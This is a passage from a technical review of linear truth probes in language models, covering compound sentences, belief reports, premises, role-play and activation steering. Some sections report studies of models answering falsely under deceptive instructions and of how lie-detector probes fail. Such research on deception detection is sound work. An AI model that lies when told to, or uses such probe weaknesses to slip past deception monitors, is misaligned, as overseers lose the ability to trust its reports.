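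Part of the conjunctions' advantage may come from the study's design. The study pooled plain statements about cities with their negations, but used the conjunctions without negated counterparts. In Marks's experience with the 13B model, such pooling usually made transfer to affirmative statements slightly worse. The pooling can't explain why conjunctions did better than disjunctions, since neither set had negated counterparts. The study also chose the best cut-off for each compound test set using that set's labels, so we can't tell from its results whether one cut-off would have worked for both operators.

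### How adding up the parts imitates "and" and "or"

The following is a calculation, not a finding about any model. Suppose a probe's score for a compound is a + b, where a is +1 if the first part is true and −1 if it is false, and b is the same for the second part.

| First part | Second part | Score | "A and B" | "A or B" | "Either both A and B or neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 2 | true | true | true |
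| true | false | 0 | false | true | false |
| false | true | 0 | false | true | false |
| false | false | −2 | false | false | true |

The only true conjunction scores 2, and the false ones score 0 or −2, so the AUROC for "and" is 1. The true disjunctions score 2 or 0, and the false one scores −2, so the AUROC for "or" is also 1. In the last column, the true sentences score 2 and −2, and the false ones both score 0. The true sentence scores higher in two of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.5. All three AUROCs stay the same for any positive weights on a and b.

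This probe ignores the operator. Computing AUROC separately for each operator can't reveal this, but applying a single cut-off to both can. The cut-off that separates true sentences from false ones lies between 0 and 2 for "and", and between −2 and 0 for "or". If the four rows of the truth table are equally common, the best single cut-off classifies only 75% of the "and" and "or" sentences combined correctly.

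Algebra shows what the probe is missing. If +1 and −1 also stand for the truth and falsity of the whole sentence, then

A and B = (a + b + ab − 1) / 2

A or B = (a + b − ab + 1) / 2

either both or neither = ab

The formulas for "and" and "or" contain the same sum, a + b, and differ only in the sign of the product ab and in a constant. Any weighted sum with access to both parts can compute a + b, but it can use ab only if the model has already combined the parts, as with "not". "Either both or neither" consists of the product alone, so adding the two parts fails completely.

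Marks and Tegmark's procedure could hide this difference even with a fixed cut-off. They balanced their conjunctions by making each part true with probability 0.71, and their disjunctions by using 0.29 instead, so a conjunction has 1.41 true parts on average and a disjunction has 0.59. They subtracted each set's average before applying a cut-off of 0.

| Compound | True parts | Distance from its set's average | Side of the cut-off | Correct? |
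|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And" | 2 | +0.59 | True | Yes |
| "And" | 1 | −0.41 | False | Yes |
| "And" | 0 | −1.41 | False | Yes |
| "Or" | 2 | +1.41 | True | Yes |
| "Or" | 1 | +0.41 | True | Yes |
| "Or" | 0 | −0.59 | False | Yes |

A probe that only counted true parts would classify both sets perfectly. If all four truth-value combinations were equally common, the average number of true parts would be 1 in both sets, and every compound with one true part would be exactly at the cut-off.

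Adding is one of several shortcuts that score well on compound sentences. The next table gives the AUROC of four idealised probes when the combinations are equally common.

| What the score depends on | "And" | "Or" | "Either both or neither" | "Exactly one" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of the parts' truth values | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Whether the second part is true | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
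| Whether both parts are true | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Whether the whole sentence is true | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The probe in the third row treats every operator as "and". Its AUROC is above 0.5 for both operators but lower for "or", much like the published results. However, if Bao and colleagues' disjunctions never have two true parts, this probe is unlikely to explain their scores, because it would give every disjunction the same score and its AUROC would be 0.5.

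### What a decisive test needs

A test that excludes these shortcuts has to use all four truth-value combinations equally often with each operator. Researchers usually balance true and false compounds instead, which makes the combinations uneven. Balancing the combinations gives unequal numbers of true and false compounds, but this matters little if the measure is AUROC, which doesn't depend on the proportion of true items.

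The test also needs one cut-off, set on atomic statements and applied to every compound without centring each set again. Even then, the additive probe could pass by responding separately to the parts and to the operator, when nothing has combined them. Suppose that the word "or" adds 2 to the probe's score. Disjunctions then score 4, 2 or 0, conjunctions still score 2, 0 or −2, and a cut-off of 1 classifies all of them correctly.

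A test can close this loophole by using operators that addition can't reproduce. "Either both or neither" and "exactly one" are especially useful together because they give opposite truth values to the same parts. If a score ignores the operator, or changes by a constant amount when the operator changes, its AUROCs on the two must sum to 1, as they do in the first three rows of the table above. An average above 0.5 therefore means that the score depends on the operator in some other way.

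The probe should be trained on atomic statements, not compounds, because models can contain products of features that they have no apparent use for. Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" before statements about cities, half of them negated, and trained a probe on LLaMA-2-13B to detect whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. The probe was almost perfect. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, a probe could still detect each word but could detect the combination no better than a simple shortcut would. A probe trained on "exactly one" sentences might likewise find a product of the two parts that the model does not use when processing the sentence.

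The last requirement is nesting, in which one compound is part of another. Compare these two forms:

- Either A and B, or C.
- A, and either B or C.

When A is false and C is true, a sentence of the first form is true and one of the second form is false, whatever B is. A probe that counts true parts gives both the same score. If the eight combinations of truth values were equally common, its AUROC would still be 0.93 on each form, so only a comparison of matched sentences would reveal the error. To tell the two forms apart, a model has to work out the truth of the inner compound, or do something equivalent. Nesting also makes it less plausible that the model has memorised a separate pattern for each kind of sentence, the way Evans's speaker learned 100 sentences one by one.

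There appears to be no published study of truth directions that meets all these conditions. The main transfer studies compare with them as follows.

| Study | Balanced combinations | One cut-off from atomic statements | Operator that addition can't imitate | Nesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | No. For "and", 50% have two true parts, 41% one and 9% none | No. Each set is centred separately | No | No |
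| *Probing the Geometry of Truth* | Not reported | No. AUROC only | No | No |
| Poulis and colleagues | No. The conjunctions are Marks and Tegmark's | No. AUROC only | Yes. Counts over five or six cities | Arguably. One task joins two counts with "and" |

The counting tasks come closest to testing this. "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" is false if the list has one German city and also if it has three, so a score that rises with the number of German cities can't track the sentence's truth. Probes for simpler statements transferred poorly to these tasks, but that may be due to the length of the list and the need to keep count. "Exactly one of these two statements is true" would test the same thing with no more facts than an ordinary conjunction, but no such test seems to have been published.

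In *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025) trained networks under controlled conditions to find truth values that make a logical formula true. Their results therefore concern networks trained for logic, not the truth directions of general language models.

*Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) uses truth directions in language models to study statements whose truth depends on that of other statements. It fitted the directions to arithmetic claims and drew conclusions from truth scores only at layers where the directions had passed a check on held-out claims. A statement's truth value was harder to recover when the dependence was circular than in a matched set where it wasn't, by 0.17 to 0.67 standard deviations across four models. The paper tests longer chains of dependence, but not nested compounds of "and" and "or".

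Researchers could learn more from the compounds they already have. Let s(TT) be a probe's average score when both parts are true, s(TF) when only the first is, and so on. For each operator, they could compute

s(TT) − s(TF) − s(FT) + s(FF)

This figure is zero for any probe that scores a sentence as a weighted sum of its parts plus a constant for the operator. If the score tracks the truth of the whole sentence, the figure is positive for "and" and negative for "or". A non-zero value for one operator might only mean that scores level off at one end of the scale, but that can't easily explain opposite signs for the same pairs of statements. None of the three transfer studies in the table reports this figure. Li and colleagues test "and" more directly by altering the truth of a single conjunct inside the model.

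## Statements reported as beliefs, preceded by premises or spoken in a role

The truth of "Paris is in Italy and Lyon is in France" depends only on where the two cities are. It is less clear what a probe should track when the claim about Paris is reported as Mary's belief, follows a premise that supports it, or is spoken by a character who accepts it. The probe could track the facts, what the text implies, or what someone in the text believes. A score that is wrong by one of these standards may be right by another, so researchers need to choose the standard before testing the probe.

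### Clauses under "believes", "knows" and "doubts"

The table shows the score that each kind of probe should give for any statement p when an earlier sentence, like the one about the misprinted atlas, makes clear whether Mary accepts p. The last three columns are for a probe that tracks the truth of the whole report.

| Is p true? | Does Mary accept p? | Truth of p | Mary's view of p | "Mary believes that p" | "Mary knows that p" | "Mary doubts that p" |
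|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | High | High | High | High | Low |
| Yes | No | High | Low | Low | Low | High |
| No | Yes | Low | High | High | Low | Low |
| No | No | Low | Low | Low | Low | High |

The first row assumes that Mary has good grounds for p, since a lucky guess isn't knowledge. "Doubts" here means that she thinks p is probably false.

Reports with "believes" can't distinguish a probe for the truth of the whole report from a probe for Mary's view, because "Mary believes that p" is true exactly when Mary thinks p is true. Reports with "doubts" can, because they are true when she thinks p is false. If the four combinations of p's truth and Mary's view are equally common, and probes are scored against the truth of the whole report, a probe for Mary's view has an AUROC of 1 on "believes" reports and 0 on "doubts" reports. A probe for the truth of p has 0.5 on both.

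"Knows" is a poor test on its own, because either of those probes would reach 0.83 on it, and a probe that added the truth of p to Mary's belief in p would reach 1, just as an additive score does on "and". The four rows also need to be equally common. They aren't in ordinary text, where people accept far more true claims than false ones, so a probe for p would look like a probe for belief.

People also don't always use these verbs as the table describes. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) notes that people sometimes say "know" of things that turned out false, as in "I knew Hillary Clinton would win the election." Its test questions avoid this reading by using the present tense and no background story. "Thinks" and "believes" can also suggest that the embedded claim is false. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) studied stories in which a character may or may not know where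 something is. Both people and the 41 language models leaned towards attributing a false belief when the question used "thinks". A probe might therefore score p lower after "Mary thinks that" because of the verb, rather than because of the facts or Mary's evidence.

No published study appears to fit a truth direction to simple statements and then test it on reports with these verbs. Two studies come close. One reads an agent's beliefs from activations without using a belief verb, and the other uses "believes" but looks for colours instead of truth values.

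### Reading what an agent believes

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B-Instruct short stories followed by a plain statement. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the milk with almond milk. Noor either sees this happen or doesn't.

| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement about the pitcher | True in the story? | True according to Noor? |
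|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | It contains almond milk. | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | It contains oat milk. | No | No |
| No | It contains almond milk. | Yes | No |
| No | It contains oat milk. | No | Yes |

The researchers trained two logistic probes on each attention head's activation at the final token, one for each of the last two columns. Probes for what was true in the story were accurate on many heads outside the earliest layers. Probes for Noor's view did no better than chance on most heads, but exceeded 80% accuracy on a group of heads in the middle layers. On some heads, a single probe could also sort statements into the four rows.

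The second result implies that the heads that work for Noor's view must contain some combination of what is in the pitcher and what she saw. If "yes" is +1 and "no" is −1, the last column is the product of the first and third columns, and no weighted sum of those two columns can reproduce their product. The same is true of "not" and the claim it negates.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so Zhu and colleagues also shifted the activations of selected heads while the model answered questions about the stories. Without the shift, Mistral-7B answered 95% of questions correctly when the character's belief was true and only 33% when it was false. Shifting towards "true for the character, false in the story" raised accuracy on false beliefs to 66% and lowered accuracy on true beliefs to 85%. Shifting along a random direction made no difference, and neither did shifting along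 the direction from the probe for the character's view alone. The model's answers can therefore be sensitive to the contrast between what the character believes and what is true in the story, but a direction that predicts the character's view well may have no effect on them.

These probes were trained on labels for Noor's beliefs. The study didn't test whether a direction fitted to sentences like "Paris is in France" would track what Noor believes is in the pitcher or what is actually in it.

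In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and had them complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". Several models with about 7 billion parameters could complete both correctly, although the base models needed a few worked examples before they stopped repeating the most recent colour.

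Steele and colleagues looked for where the model separates belief from reality by copying small parts of the activation from a run on one text into a run on another. One part carried the colour. Replacing it changed answers about reality and answers about belief to a similar degree, so it did not record whether the colour was the real one or the one Anna believed. A different part, at the position where the model answers, determined which of the two colours the model gave. Replacing that part could switch an answer from the colour Anna believed to the real one without bringing in a colour from the other text. The pattern held in Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2.

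It also made little difference whether the text stated Anna's belief or the model had to infer it from what she saw. In the base models, the part of the activation that controlled the answer in one case had 74% to 97% of its normal effect in the other.

If models treat facts about cities in the same way, their activations at the full stop of "Mary believes that Paris is in Italy" may not separately encode whether the claim is true according to Mary. The model might select her view only when later text requires it, so a probe at the full stop would fail even though the model could correctly answer questions about her view. This is speculative, because the colours in the study were arbitrary details supplied by the text and the study used only a few sentence templates.

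### What models answer about beliefs

The next two studies are behavioural. They examine models' answers and don't show which truth values a probe could read.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, ran the test described earlier, in which a user states a belief and asks "Do I believe that?", so the correct answer is always yes. The gap in accuracy between true and false claims was 28 percentage points for "I believe" and 49 for "I am certain". In the five largest models, accuracy stayed at 73% or more for every stated confidence level from "0% confident" to "80% confident". At "100% confident", accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points.

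Nguyen and Salim attribute the gap to the model mistakenly answering whether the claim is true instead of whether the user believes it. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 43% of the responses mainly checked the claim. On false claims, 25% of those responses were correct, compared with 76% of the others. Nguyen and Salim got more direct evidence by adding an instruction about fact-checking. The table shows accuracy on false claims, in percent.

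| How the user states the belief | No instruction | Must check facts | May check facts | Must not check facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain (average) | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| Am 80% confident | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

The results for "seriously doubt" support this explanation because accuracy was lower on true claims than on false ones, the reverse of the earlier gap. A model that answered whether the claim deserves doubt would say yes to false claims, which happens to be correct, and no to true ones, which is wrong. Accuracy on true claims was only 54.4% without an instruction, and an instruction not to fact-check raised it to 78.1%.

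The models can therefore often answer the question about belief, but by default they answer the question about p. Reducing attention to the embedded claim while the model answered had a similar effect in Llama 3.1 8B, raising accuracy on false claims from 59% to 71%. It had little consistent effect in the other nine models.

Some sentences can be true even though nobody can sensibly assert them. For example, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" is true whenever it is raining and the speaker hasn't noticed. The philosopher G. E. Moore described this puzzle in 1942. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on 200 such sentences. The models generally accepted them less often than ordinary sentences but more often than outright contradictions, as people do.

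When the speaker, Robin, was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points with the models' reasoning mode on and by 40 with it off. The same setting raised acceptance of ordinary sentences by only 6 points with reasoning on and 15 with it off.

Zheng and colleagues doubt that these judgements come from reasoning about the speaker. They asked the models separately which sentences Robin could say in a given situation and which situations Robin could be in when saying a given sentence. When the evidence supported p but Robin believed the opposite, the models answered that Robin could assert only "not p". But when asked about the Moorean sentence, they answered that Robin could have said it in that same situation. The reasoning traces suggest that the models apply a remembered rule. Moore's name appears in more than 89% of the traces from Claude Haiku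 5.5 and the Qwen models.

Moorean sentences, such as "It is raining, but I don't believe it is raining", would make a useful test for truth probes. When both halves are true, a probe for truth should score the sentence high, and a probe for acceptable assertions should score it low. Ordinary true and false statements can't distinguish the two probes, because the true ones are usually the acceptable ones to assert.

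### When a premise comes first

A premise can change how likely a statement is without containing that statement. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured how a probe's output for a hypothesis changes when a premise precedes it. In some examples, the premise describes a picture that the model can't see, such as "Four children are playing in some water", and the hypothesis might be "The children are wet." In others, the premises are school-science facts and the hypothesis is an answer to a question, such as that New York's shortest period of daylight comes in June.

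Each sentence appears in quotation marks, and the text then calls it "correct" or "incorrect". This lets the researchers affirm or deny a premise without rewriting it. They read the activation at the answer word for the hypothesis and combine the probe's outputs for its "correct" and "incorrect" versions into one probability. The premise effect is the change that an affirmed premise causes:

premise effect = p(hypothesis after the affirmed premise) − p(hypothesis alone)

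The premise effect should be positive for a supporting premise and negative for a contradicting one. For example, if a hypothesis has a probability of 0.50 alone and 0.90 after a supporting premise, the premise effect is 0.40. One error score adds up the effects that go in the wrong direction. The other four divide an unwanted change by the size of the premise effect, so that probes with large and small responses can be compared.

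| What precedes the hypothesis | Probability | What the score measures | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The premise with random letters in place of its own | 0.62 | Response to nonsense | 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.30 |
| An unrelated premise | 0.58 | Response to irrelevant text | 0.08 / 0.40 = 0.20 |
| The supporting premise, called incorrect | 0.60 | Support that survives the denial | 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25 |
| The supporting premise, called incorrect | 0.60 | Difference between affirming and denying | 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 |

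The last two errors are based on conflicting standards. One is that the model should accept what the text asserts, so a denied premise should offer no support. The other is that the model should rely on its own knowledge of the premise, in which case the words "correct" and "incorrect" should make no difference. The two errors always add up to at least 1, so no probe can satisfy both standards.

Schouten and colleagues trained their probes either on hypotheses alone or on hypotheses after affirmed premises. The next table gives average probabilities and errors for logistic probes on Llama2-7b, at the layer with the best accuracy. Without a premise, the average probability was about 0.5 in every row.

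| Material and training | Supporting premise, affirmed | Supporting premise, denied | Error: nonsense | Error: unrelated | Error: support survives denial | Error: affirming and denying differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, hypotheses alone | 0.78 | 0.59 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| Science, with premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| Pictures, hypotheses alone | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.77 | 1.10 |
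| Pictures, with premises | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.28 |

Even the probes trained on hypotheses alone responded to premises, but their error was near 1, meaning that random letters moved their output about as far as a relevant premise did. Training with premises roughly halved this error, though part of the reduction may come from larger premise effects, which are the denominator of the error.

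The results for denied picture descriptions are hard to defend, whether the model should follow the text or the facts. The model can't see the picture, so it has no knowledge that could override the text. Yet the probe trained with premises gave supported hypotheses an average of 0.81 when the description was denied, compared with 0.90 when it was affirmed. The probe, or the model, seems to respond to what the description mentions and largely ignore whether it is affirmed or denied. With science facts, denying the premise removed most of the support. That is right if the model should follow the text, but wrong if it should follow the facts, because the denied premises were true.

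Errors also depended on the probe. On science questions, a difference-of-means probe trained without premises had a nonsense error of 0.68, against 1.04 for logistic regression. On pictures, a variant of contrast-consistent search trained without premises barely responded to premises but was still 63% accurate, because the wording of the hypotheses in that data set partly reveals the answers.

The larger Llama2-13b did not make consistently fewer errors than Llama2-7b. In Llama2-7b, premises affected the probes in every layer where the probes beat chance, so no layer seemed to represent the truth of the hypothesis independently of its context. In a comparison of OLMo-7B with its instruction-tuned version, the tuned model's later layers responded more strongly to whether the text affirmed or denied a premise. Training as an assistant may therefore make a model more likely to treat what a text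 asserts as true. Moving a premise's activation along a truth direction also shifted the probability of the hypothesis, which suggests that the model uses the direction when it combines the premise with the hypothesis.

### Truth in the world, in the text and for a speaker

A probe's output should depend on context when only the text can settle whether a statement is true, as with the contents of a picture or the colour of Anna's cup. It can also reasonably change when a premise supplies evidence on a question about which the model is uncertain. It should never change because of nonsense or irrelevant text. For well-known facts, whether it should change depends on which kind of truth the probe is meant to track, as the invented examples below illustrate.

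| Text before the statement | Statement | In the world | Given the text | According to the person portrayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In this story, Italy annexed Paris in 1900. Jean has been at sea since 1899 and hasn't heard. | Paris is in Italy. | False | True | False |
| You are a follower of Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre of the universe. | The Earth travels around the Sun. | True | True | False |
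| Answer every question incorrectly. | Paris is in Italy. | False | False | False |

The last row shows how an instruction to lie differs from a premise. The instruction makes "Paris is in Italy" the requested answer but gives no reason to believe it. A probe whose score rises after such an instruction tracks the expected response, which is not one of the three columns.

### Instructions to answer falsely

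In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to label statements "True" or "False" under three prompts. One told the model to be honest, one was neutral, and one told it to be deceptive and answer incorrectly. On affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the factually correct label 97% of the time under the honest prompt and 10% under the deceptive one. For Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, the figures were 98% and 16%.

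The tested models gave mixed results under the deceptive instruction, although the paper reports that they all readily followed it. Mistral-7B still gave the correct label 92% of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 60%. Gemma-2-2B scored 49%, which is what a model would score if it gave the same answer to nearly everything.

Long and colleagues then trained probes on the two smaller models that had followed the instruction best. The probes read the last token before the answer and predicted the answer the prompt called for, not whether the statement was true. They were accurate under all three prompts, and their accuracy peaked near layer 14 in the Llama model and layer 21 in the Gemma model.

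These accuracies don't establish whether the truth representation flipped. The deceptive prompt reverses the required answer for every statement, and the researchers trained the probes separately for each prompt. A probe could therefore predict the deceptive answers perfectly using either a direction that follows the answer or one that tracks the facts under both prompts, since training would reverse the sign of the second. Training a probe under the honest prompt and testing it, unchanged, under the deceptive one would distinguish the two cases. An AUROC near 1 for factual truth would mean that the direction still tracks the facts, and one near 0 that it follows the answer.

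The paper argues that the factual signal survives because a single boundary in a middle layer predicts the answer each prompt requires. But a boundary that did this would track the instruction.

Their second analysis used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Average features were nearly the same under the honest and neutral prompts, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The deceptive prompt shifted them much more, especially in layers 10 to 16 of the Llama model. This shift, too, is weaker evidence of a flip than it looks, because the averages pool true and false statements. If the two are equally common, swapping their positions along a truth direction would leave the average unchanged. The shift may only reflect the instruction to lie. The study didn't alter any activations, so it can't show whether these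 features cause the false answers.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a direction in Gemma 3 27B to correct and incorrect yes-or-no answers, with no text before the question. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. On new questions, the same direction now scored incorrect answers above correct ones. As with Ying and colleagues' expectation-inverted lies, the prompt made falsehood the expected response. Without such prompts in the training data, the correct answer is usually also the expected one, so the direction could track either.

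### Playing a role

Lampinen and colleagues next added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the direction had to separate correct from incorrect answers both with and without the instruction. They tested it during scripted conversations. In one, the model comes to describe the spiritual power of chakras and finally claims to be a god. The scores for general science facts stayed roughly the same, but on questions about chakras the direction came to score incorrect answers above correct ones.

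The model's own answers changed in a similar way. It answered 95% of the general questions correctly during the conversation about chakras, but its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to 0%. In another script, two copies of a model argue over whether they are conscious. The scores for questions about consciousness swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. The scores changed very little when the questions followed a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun.

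The direction seems to follow the role that the model is playing, but only on topics that the role involves. It doesn't simply track what the preceding text says, since a story also contains false claims. The evidence comes from a few conversations, and the researchers read the activation at the words "Yes" and "No", where a probe may detect whether an answer suits the conversation.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, reached a different conclusion about historical characters. For each of 15 characters, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. All the statements were false, so only the character's view varied. The main probe was trained on Marks and Tegmark's data and read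 layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B.

A prompt describing the character was enough for the model to identify itself as that character every time. With this prompt, the probe scored falsehoods as less true, but the drop was smaller for falsehoods the character would accept than for those it would reject. The difference between the two drops averaged 0.86 on the probe's raw scale and was positive for all 15 characters. The probe therefore detects something about what the character would accept, but it still scores the accepted falsehoods close to the rejected ones.

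Sturgeon and colleagues compared this with training that changes the model's weights. They rescaled the probe so that ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They also had the model assert a false claim, then either challenged the claim or asked a question whose answer depended on it.

| Training, Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score | Claim defended when challenged | Claim used in later reasoning |
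|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training, which also trains on a description of the character's values and on self-reflection | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful data on a narrow topic, which makes the model misbehave broadly | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The probe scores in the last row are for false claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others. Still, the table shows that a model can speak fluently in character while its activations and later answers stay close to the facts. Probe scores and behaviour were also modestly related for individual statements. After training on in-character answers, the model defended about 7% of the claims one standard deviation below the average probe score and 27% of those one standard deviation above it.

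Falsehoods that the characters would accept scored 0.43 after this training. Given the small rise in the first row, they must have scored about 0.38 before it, already well above ordinary false statements. Many are discarded scientific theories that sound plausible and appear in books as things people once believed, and the researchers acknowledge that the probe may partly track plausibility. They also found that a probe trained on plain text fell to chance in layers 24 to 30 of this model when the statements appeared in a chat format, but it reached an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56. Researchers who probed the middle layers could therefore have mistaken the effect of the chat format for an effect of role-play.

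von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 answers from three models. Each question had a correct answer that the model gave as a normal assistant, and a false one that it gave while playing, say, a flat-earther. In the original data, the prompt alone reveals which answer is false. The researchers therefore also placed both answers under the flat-earther's prompt. Many of the probes failed, especially in this version.

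To find out what the probes were tracking instead, von Klinski and colleagues built datasets in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, but the model is not instructed to express this false belief. In another, only the wrong answer follows a formatting instruction. In a third, earlier examples make the wrong answer more probable. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests.

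The two studies of role-play seem to conflict, because Sturgeon and colleagues found that a truth probe stayed close to the facts, whereas several probes failed von Klinski and colleagues' tests. Sturgeon and colleagues put the statements in the user's message, while von Klinski and colleagues used answers that the models had produced themselves. But Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements to the model's turn, so position alone is unlikely to explain the conflict. The probes' training data is a more likely explanation. Several of the failing probes had been trained on examples in which the prompt told the model to be honest or deceptive. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, with added answers that conflicted with an instruction. It separated correct answers from falsehoods like the flat-earther's better than the earlier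 probes did, and it passed all three tests. In these models, at least, a probe can still read some of the information about what the ordinary assistant would call true while the model plays another character.

Even a reliable probe of this kind would leave some cases unresolved. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe to Qwen2.5-7B's first answers and applied it unchanged after the user had replied. The probe's score tracked the answer the model went on to keep. The user's reply may have changed what the model treats as true, or the probe may have been measuring the model's commitment to an answer all along. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a similar problem for experiments that change the context. The new text might alter the model's beliefs, start a role-play or give the model a reason to mislead, and any of these could produce the same false answer.

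## Whether moving activations along the direction changes what the model says

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. Suppose an activation has two numbers, each +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the model answers "TRUE" whenever the first number is positive. A probe with weights (0, 1) would classify every statement correctly from the second number, but changing that number would not affect the model's answers. The direction Zhu and colleagues found for Noor's view was a real example of this. Researchers test for such cases by altering activations in three main ways.

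### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to an activation while the model runs:

x′ = x + αd

Here x is the activation, d is the direction rescaled to length 1, and α is the dose. The researcher changes the activation at a chosen layer and one or more token positions, runs the remaining layers, and compares the output with that of an unaltered run. The right dose depends on the typical size of activations, which differs between models and layers. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that a fixed dose had negligible or inconsistent effects in a pilot, so its main experiment sets the dose as a multiple of the layer's average activation size.

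Ablation subtracts whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

x′ = x − (x · d)d

If x is (5, 0) and d is (0.6, 0.8), then x · d is 3 and the new activation is (3.2, −2.4), which has a score of zero along d. Ablation doesn't always remove the information the probe used. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Belrose and colleagues (2023) which implies that removing a single direction prevents every linear probe from detecting truth only if that direction is the difference of means. In the earlier example, the difference of means was (4, 0) and the covariance-corrected direction was (5, −6). Ablating the corrected direction would leave the true and false averages 77% as far apart as before.

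Patching need not copy a whole activation. Copying only the part along d, from a run on a source text into a run on a base text, gives

x′ = x_base + (d · x_source − d · x_base)d

An interchange intervention replaces an activation's score along the direction d with the score of an activation from another text, the source. If the base activation scores −3 and the source scores 2, the altered activation scores 2 and is otherwise unchanged. Because the new score comes from a real text, patching is less likely than a large steering change to push the model into a state that no text would produce. Researchers can also patch the activation for one clause of a compound sentence and check whether the model's true-or-false answer for the whole sentence changes.

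A change in the output means little without controls. Researchers usually compare it with the effect of moving activations by the same amount in a random direction. This is a weak control, because in a space of thousands of dimensions a random direction barely overlaps with any direction the model uses. A direction with a known but irrelevant meaning is a stricter control. Researchers should also test an unrelated task. If steering towards "true" also makes a model answer "TRUE" when asked whether a sentence is in Spanish, the direction probably makes the word more likely without changing what the model judges to be true. They should also check that the model still writes coherent text, since damaging the model changes its answers too.

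Another useful check is whether reversing the push reverses the effect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested a direction that predicted whether a model's answer was correct. Pushing activations either way along it had similar effects, which depended only on the size of the push, and the few answers that changed were mostly the same borderline cases. By contrast, pushing along a refusal direction in the same study raised refusals from 0% to 30% on one set of prompts. The paper's explanation is that a model can always begin a refusal, whereas a correct answer requires a specific fact that no single direction can supply.

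### Marks and Tegmark's interventions

Marks and Tegmark patched activations in LLaMA-2-13B and found three places where doing so affected the answer: the word that differed between the true and false statements, the end of the statement (its last word and full stop), and the end of the prompt, where the activations already encoded the coming "TRUE" or "FALSE". They intervened at the end of the statement, in the layers where patching had an effect.

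The prompt contained two labelled statements about Spanish words, one false and one true, then a new statement followed by "This statement is:". The researchers added the truth direction when the new statement was false and subtracted it when the statement was true. They scaled each direction so that adding it would raise the probe's score from that of the average false statement to that of the average true one.

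They measured the result with PD, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". For false statements, the normalised indirect effect is

(PD after the intervention − PD before) / (PD for true statements − PD for false statements)

If PD averaged 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, the gap between them would be 1.2. An intervention that raised the average for false statements to 0.3 would then have an effect of 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75. An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones. The formula for true statements swaps the roles of true and false.

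| Training text | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, negated cities | Logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, negated cities | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger than | Logistic | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
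| Larger than | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger than, smaller than | Logistic | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Larger than, smaller than | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely endings | Logistic | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
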